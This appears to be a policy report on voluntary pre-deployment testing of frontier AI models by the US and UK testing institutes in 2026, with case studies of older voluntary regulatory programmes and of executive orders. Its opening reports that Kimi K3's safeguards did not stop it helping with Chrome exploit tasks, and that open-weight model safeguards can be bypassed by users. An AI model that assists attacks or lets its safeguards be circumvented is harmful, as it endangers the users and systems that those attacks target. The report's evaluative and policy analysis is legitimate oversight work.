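The centre tested a successor, Kimi K3, with UK AISI and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code, to measure how far each model got towards a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, 24.4%. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and the Chinese models in none. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated 32-step intrusion in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with any of these tasks.

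Even this assessment relied partly on consent, because the institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which only the developers could arrange. Without the agreements, the institutes could still have tested Kimi K3, but they would have had a much poorer basis of comparison for judging how dangerous it was.

The main drawback of testing open-weight models this way is that the results arrive too late to prevent anything. CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

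Because of that gap, pre-deployment testing of closed models also gives early warning about open-weight models. When testers find a new hacking ability in an unreleased American model, they learn roughly what anyone will be able to download later that year. The government gets a few months to prepare, even though the developers of the open-weight models have not agreed to any testing. If American companies stopped cooperating, this warning would become shorter and less reliable.

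### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the two longest-standing US signatories offered outside testers closer access than the announced agreements provide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company over a long period instead of receiving a model shortly before launch, so they could see models used only internally, learn early of planned releases, and check whether the released version was the one tested.

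Embedding evaluators at a developer would also make minimal compliance easier to notice. A developer can deliver a model a week late without attracting attention, but it would find it harder to send home evaluators whose arrival it had announced. The difficulty would depend on who picks and pays the evaluators and whether they may disagree with the company publicly.

The pledges are still voluntary, so the companies could restrict or end this access, as they can with any private evaluation firm. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing would have if officials also encouraged the largest companies to evaluate themselves or hire others to do so. The Trump administration encouraged this in September, when it asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under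 a voluntary pact, without saying how it would monitor them.

Embedded evaluators could help a government tester by telling it when to look and what to ask for. But companies could also cite them to argue that government testing duplicates work already under way. Private testing would then displace government testing before any law existed, as critics of voluntary testing worry.

### Changes at the US centre in 2026

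The US government's own changes to the arrangement began in April 2026 with a dispute over who should run CAISI. The Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, but the White House had him resign four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, says the White House acted after it realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. At the time, the White House was in a bitter dispute with the company, which had refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon.

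Burns had already given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post, Tom's Hardware reported, so his removal looks more like a consequence of the quarrel with Anthropic than an ordinary decision about a financial conflict of interest. It also set an awkward precedent for hiring, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them, and any of those companies could fall out with the White House.

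His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when a senior Commerce official described it to The Information. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, summarises that report. If the official was right, the White House had a say in running the centre months before anyone reported a new chain of command.

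In May the Commerce Department took down the web page announcing the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times). Neither account suggests that the agreements lapsed. But the announcement was the main public source on what the three companies had agreed to, and the government could withdraw it without consulting them.

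Trump signed the order on 2 June, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The following week, the same Journal story reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order.

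The reports stopped in June, though the Associated Press wrote that Congress started asking why in August. A Republican senator had already written to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on strategic competition with China, sent Lutnick a list of questions in August.

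The halt was also incomplete at first. NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both models were Chinese, and the administration had reason to publicise that they were weaker than American ones. Khanna complained that the latest evaluations no longer covered censorship and propaganda, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study these and publish the results where appropriate. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The most likely sequence is an order in June, exceptions for the two Chinese models in July, and no published model assessments after that.

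The June order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The administration has a plausible security argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But that does not justify withholding everything, because a report can give a success rate without explaining how to carry out the attack, and UK AISI has kept publishing results on the same companies' models. The Journal's sources also described a contest over control, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

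The White House's own voluntary testing framework was also still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

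Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, three months after he started. Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had ousted him as well as Burns, but the evidence for this is thin. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* reported that officials had not said why he left. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his existing job, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

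The reported changes to the centre's staff mattered more than its renaming as CAISSI in the autumn. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

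Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Earlier in the year, the centre's distance from the White House left it with little influence, which gives the second view some support. Transformer found that CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government put export controls on it, but that the results seemed to have had little effect on the decision. However, an informal reporting line is a poor remedy because outsiders cannot tell who instructed the testers or whether anyone changed their findings before passing them on.

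### Budget and staff

Published figures for the centre's budget differ in whether they include a temporary loan. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year that Congress appropriated. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. The centre is spreading the loan over two years, so Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, a third of it temporary. By that estimate, the British budget is almost six times the American one, not eight times.

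Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. That would leave the US centre with a few dozen people to handle five American signatories, a stream of Chinese models and requests from the rest of the government. Some of them are very good, including the head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But a team this small loses a lot when three of its senior officials move elsewhere. It also has few people to spare when a developer delivers a model late and wants a quick answer.

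### Developers' goodwill and the government's

Voluntary testing needs goodwill from both sides, and the US record since 2024 suggests that the goodwill of the government of the day matters at least as much as that of the developers. More developers signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs instead of leaving. The government was responsible for the removal of a director, the missing announcement and the halt in publication. Meanwhile, OpenAI and other companies were talking to officials about preserving CAISI's power.

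The companies' support was partly self-interested. A small civilian office that shares its findings and cannot block a launch is easy to work with, and the likely alternative was a process run by security agencies that might slow releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, worried about overzealous testing regardless of who ran it.

Outsiders can also detect cutbacks by the government more easily than cutbacks by a developer. Officials leak, members of Congress write letters, and deleted web pages leave traces. If a developer gave CAISI an inferior version of a model, perhaps ten people would know, and most of them would have signed confidentiality agreements. The absence of public complaints about American signatories is therefore only partly reassuring, particularly now that the centre no longer publishes results that might have helped outsiders notice a problem.

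The strongest argument against seeing the agreements as dependent on politics is that they have continued. The Trump administration kept an office it had inherited from a president whose AI policies it rejected, and it did not let the agreements lapse. Testing also continued despite the halt in publication. Transformer's two sources said in summer 2026 that evaluations and research were going ahead as before, and the Journal's sources said the centre was still assessing models internally. Both sides seem to find testing before release useful enough to continue it through a change of president and a great deal of disorder.

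Access to models continued, but the purpose of the testing, the independence of the testers and the public's ability to see results all changed within about eighteen months of the centre's first renaming. None of these changes required a developer's agreement or an act of Congress. They bear on the claim that voluntary testing helps prepare for legislation. A centre that tests in private can still build skill, but legislators cannot use findings they never see, and both Budd and Khanna had to request them by letter.

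A legal duty of access would deal with late delivery, weak versions of models and developers that never signed. It would not have kept Burns in his job or the assessments on the website, because the government made those decisions itself. Protecting the tester from its own government would take a law setting out how the director is appointed and removed, what the centre must publish and to whom it reports.

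## What older voluntary programmes show about when law follows

Governments made voluntary agreements with industry long before AI, mostly about pollution. Economists usually say companies sign these agreements to avoid a law they would like even less. This theory explains the signing fairly well, but it is less useful for predicting whether a law follows anyway. The best evidence on that comes from programmes old enough to show whether one did.

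### Agreements made under threat of legislation

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the best-known model, in which a regulator and a polluting firm bargain over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut by law, and both sides know how likely this is. The same cut costs less under an agreement, because the firm can choose its own methods and the government spends less on administration.

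Suppose a law would cost the firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The firm then accepts any agreement that costs it less than 40. The regulator weighs the benefits in a similar way, and accepts a smaller cut in pollution than the law would bring because the agreed cut is certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), shows that a single firm and its regulator can always find an agreement that both prefer to waiting to see whether the law passes.

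The agreement may still be weak, because the firm has little to fear and offers little when legislation is unlikely. A more likely law generally produces a larger cut, and a strong enough threat can bring the cut to the level that is best for society as a whole, though the model doesn't guarantee this. With several firms, each would like the others to make the cuts that avert the law, and this free-riding can prevent an agreement.

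In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), firms first cut some pollution on their own, without bargaining. Consumers then decide whether to press for regulation, which takes money and effort. The firms try to cut just enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

Suppose a law would be worth 30 to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them 20. If firms voluntarily make cuts worth 11, the law would add only 19, so nobody campaigns. If the campaign cost 29, cuts worth 2 would be enough to prevent it. In both cases consumers prefer the voluntary cuts to paying for a campaign, but they get much less when organising is hard.

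Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases where membership rose. Membership is a rough measure of that threat, since members may also complain to the local plant or boycott its products, but the result fits the theory.

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2008), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, tried to separate the effect of a voluntary programme from the effect of the threat of regulation. They studied metal finishing, an industry in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary programme while companies also faced possible regulation. According to *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a short research summary from Boston College, voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions,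 while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Companies in a voluntary programme may therefore behave well more because of the threat of regulation than because of the programme itself.

Neither model was built to show whether an agreement leads to a law. In Segerson and Miceli's model, legislation may follow if the talks fail, so a successful deal means no law. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, firms act early to prevent legislation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the source of the threat more realistically, by making the chance of legislation depend on a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters, but it also treats the agreement as an alternative to the stricter policy. These models leave out the possibility that a regulator learns from an agreement how to write a workable law.

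### A worked example of the decision to sign

A small change to the theory allows for that possibility. Suppose a hypothetical firm is deciding whether to accept voluntary testing. Testing would cost it V and bring it a benefit B, such as free security advice or a better reputation. A legal mandate would cost it C. The chance of a mandate is p if the firm declines and q if it accepts.

If the firm stays out, its expected cost is p × C. If it signs, its expected cost is V − B + q × C. It therefore signs when

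V − B < (p − q) × C.

The left side is the net cost of the agreement, and the right side is the expected saving from making a mandate less likely. If C = 100, V = 5, B = 0, p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, signing costs 5 and saves an expected 10, so the firm signs even though testing brings it no other benefit.

Now suppose signing teaches the government how to run a mandate, which makes one more likely and raises q to 0.5. The right side becomes −10, and the firm signs only if B exceeds 15.

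Outsiders usually don't know the benefit B. A firm with a benefit of 20 signs in both cases, so its signature fits both the claim that voluntary agreements lead to law and the claim that they replace it. Outsiders could infer more from the signature if the benefit were clearly zero, because the firm would then sign only if it believed, perhaps wrongly, that signing lowers the chance of a mandate by more than 5 percentage points.

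Some firms want a mandate because it would bind their rivals. Suppose the mandate still costs the firm 100, but the firm gains 120 when competitors bear the same burden. The mandate is now worth a net 20 to the firm, so C becomes −20 and the firm's preferences reverse.

| Effect of the mandate on the firm | Signing lowers its chance to 0.3 | Signing leaves its chance at 0.4 | Signing raises its chance to 0.5 |
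|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the firm 100 | Signs even with no benefit | Signs if B exceeds 5 | Signs if B exceeds 15 |
| Gains the firm 20 | Signs if B exceeds 7 | Signs if B exceeds 5 | Signs if B exceeds 3 |

A firm that wants its rivals regulated is more willing to sign a voluntary agreement if it expects the agreement to lead to law. Innes and Sam (2008) include this among the motives for voluntarily reducing pollution, since stricter standards can raise rivals' costs. The motive is most plausible for a firm that already meets the standard and whose competitors don't.

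A firm may also sign to influence the mandate's terms. Suppose a mandate would cost the firm 100, and testing under the agreement costs it 5. Signing raises the chance of a mandate from 0.4 to 0.5, but it also leads the legislature to copy the agreement, which cuts the mandate's cost to 60. The firm's expected cost is 40 if it stays out and 35 if it signs, so it would sign even with no other benefit, although signing makes the law more likely.

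The same arithmetic gives firms a reason to free-ride. Suppose there are five firms, a mandate would cost each of them 100, and signing costs 5. If each signature lowers the chance of a mandate by 2 percentage points, a firm's own signature saves it only 2, so nobody signs, even though each firm would save 10 if all five did. A trade association could solve this by making participation a condition of membership, and a government could solve it by offering each signatory something worth more than 3.

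A firm has to guess at p and q, which the example treats as fixed and known. A minister can raise p by threatening a bill, and an accident can raise both suddenly, so a firm's decision to sign reflects what it expected at the time.

### Genetically engineered foods

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run one of the most successful voluntary programmes, measured by participation. In 1992 it issued a policy on foods from new plant varieties, including genetically engineered ones, and said it expected developers to consult it before selling them. Under procedures published in 1996, a developer meets the agency to discuss safety and nutrition, collects data, and then submits a summary of its own assessment. The FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) reports that the agency had evaluated data from more than 45 consultations and believed every developer with a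 product on the American market had taken part. By April 2002 it had evaluated 50 foods, according to *Genetically Modified Foods*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

Developers had good reasons to consult the FDA voluntarily. The agency could already seize unlawful food, ask a court to stop its sale, or seek the prosecution of whoever sold it. Any substance that counted as a food additive also needed the FDA's approval before sale, and consulting early let a company find out which of its products would need that approval. Calgene, for example, developed the Flavr Savr tomato, an early engineered food, using a gene that confers resistance to two antibiotics. Its consultation about the protein the gene produces led it into the compulsory approval process, and the FDA approved the protein in 1994.

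*Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, Cochran's article on the proposed rule, also describes a credential that developers received at the end of consultation, stating that they had met the "prevailing standard of care". The credential could help a company that later had to defend itself in court. In the worked example's terms, B was high and V was mostly the cost of writing up tests that a careful developer would run anyway.

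The push for a mandatory rule came from the public. The FDA held three public meetings in 1999 and received more than 35,000 comments about its policy. It concluded that no new scientific information cast doubt on the safety of the foods already on sale, but that some people doubted companies would keep coming forward and disliked how little of the process they could see. BioCentury's *FDA biofood protocol* (2000) reported that the agency planned to make the reviews mandatory, and that it said it wanted to strengthen consumer confidence and had no safety concern.

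The rule the agency proposed in January 2001 would have required developers to notify it at least 120 days before a food went on sale. In comments to the agency, FMI (2001), the food retailers' trade association, described the rule as formalising the voluntary process. The earlier consultation would have remained a recommendation, and developers would have submitted much the same kind of information as before. The rule would mainly have added the obligation to notify, a deadline and more public disclosure.

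The FDA never finished the rule. GAO found that by July 2008 the agency had taken no action to finalise it because it believed voluntary notice was sufficient. A bill the House passed in 2015 would have continued the consultations and added a notification system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology*. The law Congress enacted the next year dealt only with labelling. GAO still described the consultations as voluntary in 2016, and the FDA's 2024 guidance on gene-edited plants took the same voluntary approach.

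Near-complete participation is probably one reason the rule was never adopted. An agency that believes companies already tell it about every product has trouble explaining what a new duty would add, beyond protection if a company later refuses. In autumn 2000, a few months before the FDA proposed the rule, food companies recalled taco shells and other products after tests found StarLink maize, an engineered variety that the EPA had allowed only for animal feed and industrial use. The recalls embarrassed regulators but did little to strengthen the case for the rule. A duty to notify the FDA would not have prevented the contamination, because the government already knew about the crop and had failed to keep it out of food.

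### Nanomaterials

The EPA had much less success when it asked companies about nanomaterials, substances made of particles so small that they can behave differently from the same chemical in bulk. In January 2008 it started a voluntary programme with a basic part, in which companies would report what they already knew about their materials, and an in-depth part, in which they would help develop new test data.

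By December 2008, 29 companies had submitted information on 123 nanomaterials. In an interim report the following month, the EPA estimated that the submissions left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Only four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part of the programme, and the agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

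Companies had little reason to take part. A company that did had to spend staff time and disclose details of its products, and might draw attention to a hazard that its competitors had kept quiet about. In return it received no certificate and no promise that the EPA would leave its material alone. Staying out carried little risk, because the agency was unlikely to learn what the company hadn't reported.

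The low turnout gave the EPA a reason to use a power it had held since 1976, when the Toxic Substances Control Act authorised it to require information from chemical manufacturers. It proposed a rule in 2015 and issued the final version in January 2017. Companies that made or processed certain nanomaterials had to tell the EPA how much they produced, how they made and used the material, and what they knew about exposure and health effects. For new materials, companies generally had to report 135 days before production.

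The rule hardened only the least demanding element of the voluntary programme, making compulsory roughly what the basic part had requested. It didn't require companies to carry out new tests, the part of the programme that had failed most completely. It also gave the EPA no new power to approve or block a material, although the agency could already restrict chemicals under other parts of the act.

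The timing weakens the case that the programme led to the rule. Nine years passed between the start of the programme and the final rule, which the EPA published about a week before a change of president. The agency could have used the 1976 power in 2008. The participation figures are consistent with two explanations, that the voluntary programme may have made the rule possible by showing how little companies would volunteer, or that it may have delayed the rule.

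### Foreign investment

US screening of foreign investment took far longer to harden into legal authority and went further. President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of officials from several departments, by executive order in 1975. It had little to do for a decade. Then Fujitsu, a Japanese company, tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild, and in 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds.

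Buyers and sellers still did not have to tell the government about a deal, but many filed a notice with the committee because the government would not normally reopen a deal it had cleared. If nobody had filed a notice, the government could undo the deal years later. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Ralls had filed only after completing the purchase.

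Companies filed 65 notices in 2009 and 237 in 2017. The participation rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knew how many relevant deals companies had left out. The committee had to look for unreported deals itself. It also lacked authority over many small investments that gave a foreign investor access to sensitive technology without control of the company.

By 2017, members of both parties worried that Chinese investors were using such stakes to get American technology. In August 2018 Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act extended the committee's reach to some minority investments and made filing compulsory for certain deals in which a foreign government had a substantial interest. It also let the committee require filings for deals involving critical technologies, and the committee began doing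 so within months. Anyone who failed to make a required filing could be fined up to the value of the deal.

The new system kept most of the old one. The same committee reviews deals confidentially, negotiates conditions with the parties and refers the hardest cases to the president. The law made filing mandatory for some transactions, but it remains voluntary for most, and the safe harbour still gives parties a reason to file. Congress also made voluntary filing easier by letting parties submit a short declaration instead of a full notice.

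CFIUS acquired its legal authority in an unusual order. Congress gave the president the power to block deals in 1988, put the committee itself into statute in 2007 after a dispute over a Dubai company's purchase of port operations, and added a duty to file in 2018. Stronger powers can therefore come before a reviewing body has its own statutory basis. The long period of voluntary filing also depended on the power to block deals, because without it the safe harbour that companies gained from clearance would have had no value.

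### Responsible Care and the limits of membership

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme differs in kind because a trade association ran it and no regulator took part. It is useful here because researchers could measure whether member companies kept their promises. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started the programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and a steep fall in public confidence. One of its purposes was to avoid government intervention, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

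Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste and emissions but set no amounts. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

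King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a firm's management of its facilities with that of similar facilities elsewhere.

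The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and heavily dependent on chemicals, and they polluted more than comparable firms. After joining, they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

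The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after the programme began, but mostly because of non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to these firms and put pressure on them. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They also found no evidence that membership reduced pollution.

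Later evidence is more favourable to the programme. It began requiring independent certification of every participant in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King himself reports that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern about the industry. Companies could have gained some of this large benefit during the years when membership brought no measurable environmental improvement.

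King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. It had fewer members, they competed less, and it had the backing of a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure seems to have worked better when a member that ignored it could lose its right to operate.

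Responsible Care did not prevent legislation. Congress added new rules on chemical accidents to the Clean Air Act in November 1990, thirteen months after the programme began. But the bill was already before Congress when the association adopted the programme, so the programme can hardly have caused the legislation, although the order of events alone would suggest that it did.

### Conditions for hardening

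| Programme | Participation | Trigger for change | Legal power already in reserve | What the later rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA food consultations | Apparently every marketed product | Public distrust | Seizure, court orders, prosecution, approval of additives | Would have kept the consultation and its data; never finalised |
| EPA nanomaterials | About a tenth of materials | Poor participation | Compulsory reporting under a 1976 act | The basic reporting, without new testing |
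| Foreign investment | 237 notices in 2017; unreported deals unknown | Chinese stakes in technology companies | President's power to block or undo deals | The committee, the safe harbour and voluntary filing for most deals |

In both cases where law followed, the government could point to something important that the voluntary programme had missed. The EPA had an estimate of the materials missing from its programme, and Congress could cite a type of investment that the committee could not reach. The FDA could point to no such gap. Its critics feared that companies might one day stop cooperating, but that fear was not enough to get a rule finished.

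Of the three programmes, the one with the highest participation stayed voluntary, while the one with the lowest led to a rule. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a well-run voluntary programme will grow into law. High participation can help a bill by showing that compliance is practical, but it also removes the most obvious argument for legislating. A programme seems most likely to become law when most responsible companies take part and a few important ones conspicuously don't.

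Government held legal power in reserve in all three cases, so that power can't explain why their outcomes differed. It did affect how programmes hardened into law. The EPA could write its rule without new legislation, and Congress could extend a thirty-year-old system of investment control. A voluntary programme with no legal power behind it would need a legislature to take a much bigger step.

The two rules that took effect were also modest, requiring companies to report information to the government without introducing a general requirement to obtain permission. The government's strongest power over foreign takeovers was created in 1988 in response to alarm about a particular deal. A voluntary programme may therefore lead fairly naturally to a duty to notify, but a power over the release of AI models seems to require an event that causes similar alarm.

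Someone in government also has to want the rule enough to finish it. The FDA stopped work on its rule even though it had a draft, a legal theory and tens of thousands of comments. The EPA kept working on its rule for eight years after its discouraging interim report. Supporters of investment screening attached their bill to defence legislation that Congress passes every year.

Three cases are far too few to establish any of this. In *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, Mazurek counted 42 voluntary federal initiatives that the EPA and trade associations had developed since 1988 in environmental policy alone. Even if these three were a random sample, two successes out of three would be consistent with a true rate of hardening anywhere from about 9% to 99%. But the sample isn't random, because these programmes are well known partly because something happened to them, while a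 programme that quietly closed after four years leaves little to study.

Three cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. The programmes differ in industry, decade, agency and political climate as well as in participation. The nanomaterials and foreign investment programmes might have hardened into law because of who held power in 2017 and 2018. All three programmes also dealt mainly with information that companies already had, while testing an AI model requires the government to do difficult technical work of its own.

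The cases are better at ruling things out. The FDA's experience is enough to refute the claim that voluntary programmes always harden, even when an agency has drafted the rule. CFIUS refutes the claim that a long and busy voluntary programme always prevents a duty. They also suggest what to look for in the case of AI:

- a capable model that the government missed, or an important developer that refused to take part;
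- an existing legal power that officials could use against a developer that stays out;
- a benefit, like the CFIUS safe harbour, that gives companies a reason to cooperate even when no new law is in prospect;
- a proposed duty that would ask signatories for little more than they already provide;
- an official or legislator willing to spend years on the rule, and a bill that is likely to pass for other reasons.

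## How the US government used existing powers to influence releases

Congress has never given a federal agency the power to approve AI models, but two presidents have gained some influence over developers in other ways. They used export controls, executive orders, public pledges and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on defence supplies. The government could drop each of these as quickly as it had adopted it.

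### The 2023 reporting requirement

President Biden started with voluntary pledges from leading AI companies, which promised in July 2023 to set up systems to monitor themselves. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, said the administration knew they would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*).

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to the Commerce Department. The reports covered its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

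Companies had to report to the government, but they didn't have to submit models for government testing or wait for an answer before launch. A company that refused to report risked prosecution under the 1950 act, whereas leaving a testing agreement carries no penalty. Critics doubted that Congress had meant a law about defence supplies to cover routine reports on commercial software.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring the reports every quarter. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

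A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature. Removing a regulation usually takes months, because the agency has to propose the repeal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court would uphold. Only Congress can repeal a statute. If Commerce had finished its rule in time, the reporting requirement would probably have lasted somewhat longer.

The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal force, but they outlasted the reporting requirement, which was legally binding but had no statute of its own. A compulsory measure is therefore not always more durable than a voluntary one.

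### The order of June 2026

By spring 2026 the Trump administration was worried about models that could find and exploit security flaws, but its members disagreed about what to do. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* draws on Politico's reporting to describe three camps. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Claude Mythos, because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. David Sacks, the former AI adviser, favoured innovation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models, and they largely got their way.

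Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. Technology executives had already gathered at the White House, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, but he rejected the draft after speaking to Sacks. The version he signed on 2 June is almost the same, except that it cut the government's review from 90 days to 30. Reports differ on whether the 90-day review would have been mandatory. If it was voluntary, as LaCasse describes it, the change saved developers time without removing any legal duty.

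The full text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that passes is a covered frontier model.
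3. The developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days precede the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. For example, a developer that wants its partners to have a model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. It could then release the model to the public in November or whenever it liked, because the order sets no interval between the two releases. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Skadden interprets this as an expectation that developers will release such models in stages.

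Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would be within the order's terms. The developer could also launch the model whatever the testers found. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss risks if it was too short, if major developers declined to take part, or if officials defined covered models too narrowly.

The definition depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The US centre tests for biological risks under its own agreements, but the order gave it no lead role. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials.

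Because the threshold is classified, a company planning a launch can't be sure in advance whether the process applies. Under Biden's order, a company could tell whether it had to report by counting the operations in a planned training run. Hacking ability is a better guide to danger than computing power, but a company can measure it only after training much of the model, and it must also ask the government what the threshold is.

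Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. According to PBS, the White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

Section 3(c) gives developers less protection than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section. Section 5 preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, and prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The order didn't create a licence for frontier models or rule out requiring one, and Anthropic needed a licence ten days later.

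### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

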